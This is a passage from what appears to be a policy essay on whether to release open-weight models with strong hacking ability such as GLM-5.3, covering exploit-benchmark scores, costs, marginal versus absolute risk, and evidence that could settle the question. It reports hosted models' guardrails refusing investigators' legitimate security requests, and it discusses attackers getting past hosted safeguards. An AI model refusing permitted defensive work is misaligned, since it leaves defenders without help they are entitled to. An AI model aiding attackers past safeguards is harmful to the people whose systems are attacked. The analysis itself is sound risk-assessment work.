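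Defenders may also need models they can run themselves. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Investigators have to examine attack code, and a hosted classifier may not be able to tell them from the attacker. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Guillermo Rauch, the head of Vercel, whose engineers had tested GLM-5.3, expected its low price to make it "a boon for defensive security work".

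On a general index of useful tasks, GLM-5.3 costs $0.68 per task and Claude Opus 5, which scores slightly higher, costs $2.34. A volunteer project with $1,000 could therefore run about 1,470 such tasks with GLM-5.3 or 430 with Opus 5. Attackers pay the same prices, so defenders gain more only if they can find and repair flaws faster than attackers can use them.

How much risk a model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. In Z.AI's tests, GLM-5.3 scored below the best hosted models on ExploitBench, but 22 points above Kimi K3, then its strongest open-weight rival. People who think criminals can easily get past the safeguards on hosted models will see little added risk, while those who think the safeguards mostly work will compare GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 and see a large jump.

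Small additions can also build up if each new release becomes the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row each score three points higher than the one before, every developer can call its own step minor, although the total rise is 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well as the danger it adds. In hacking, recent steps have been larger than three points. The best open-weight score on ExploitBench went from 24% with GLM-5.2 in June to 32% with Kimi K3 and 54% with GLM-5.3 in August.

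### What evidence would change minds?

The case for a lower threshold would be weaker if open-weight models with high test scores were poor at real attacks. The American and British government institutes found some evidence of this in July, when they tested Kimi K3. On 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best hosted models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, nevertheless found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 has since done better still, so the July results may not apply to it.

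Tamper resistance that held up against outside testers would also weaken the case for a lower threshold, because a downloaded model could then keep some of its protection. So would figures showing that defenders had used an open-weight model to fix most of the flaws it could find before attackers exploited them. Z.AI's count of 2,400 flaws is a start, but a flaw stays dangerous until the people who run the software install a fix. It would be more useful to count how many of those flaws were still unpatched on ordinary computers on the day the weights were released and three months later.

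People who count only added risk should change their minds if attackers switched to a new open-weight model soon after its release and succeeded where they had failed before. A single incident can't show this. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, but the attackers might have managed it with other tools. Comparing many attacks before and after a release would be more informative, though investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

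The argument that defenders need open weights would also be weaker if hosted models worked equally well for them. A developer could test this by offering small security teams hosted access with quick approval, low prices and fewer false refusals, then comparing how many flaws they fix with how many similar teams fix using a downloaded model. If the hosted teams did as well, publishing the weights would add little for defence, though it would still let people adapt the model, study it and keep their data on their own machines.
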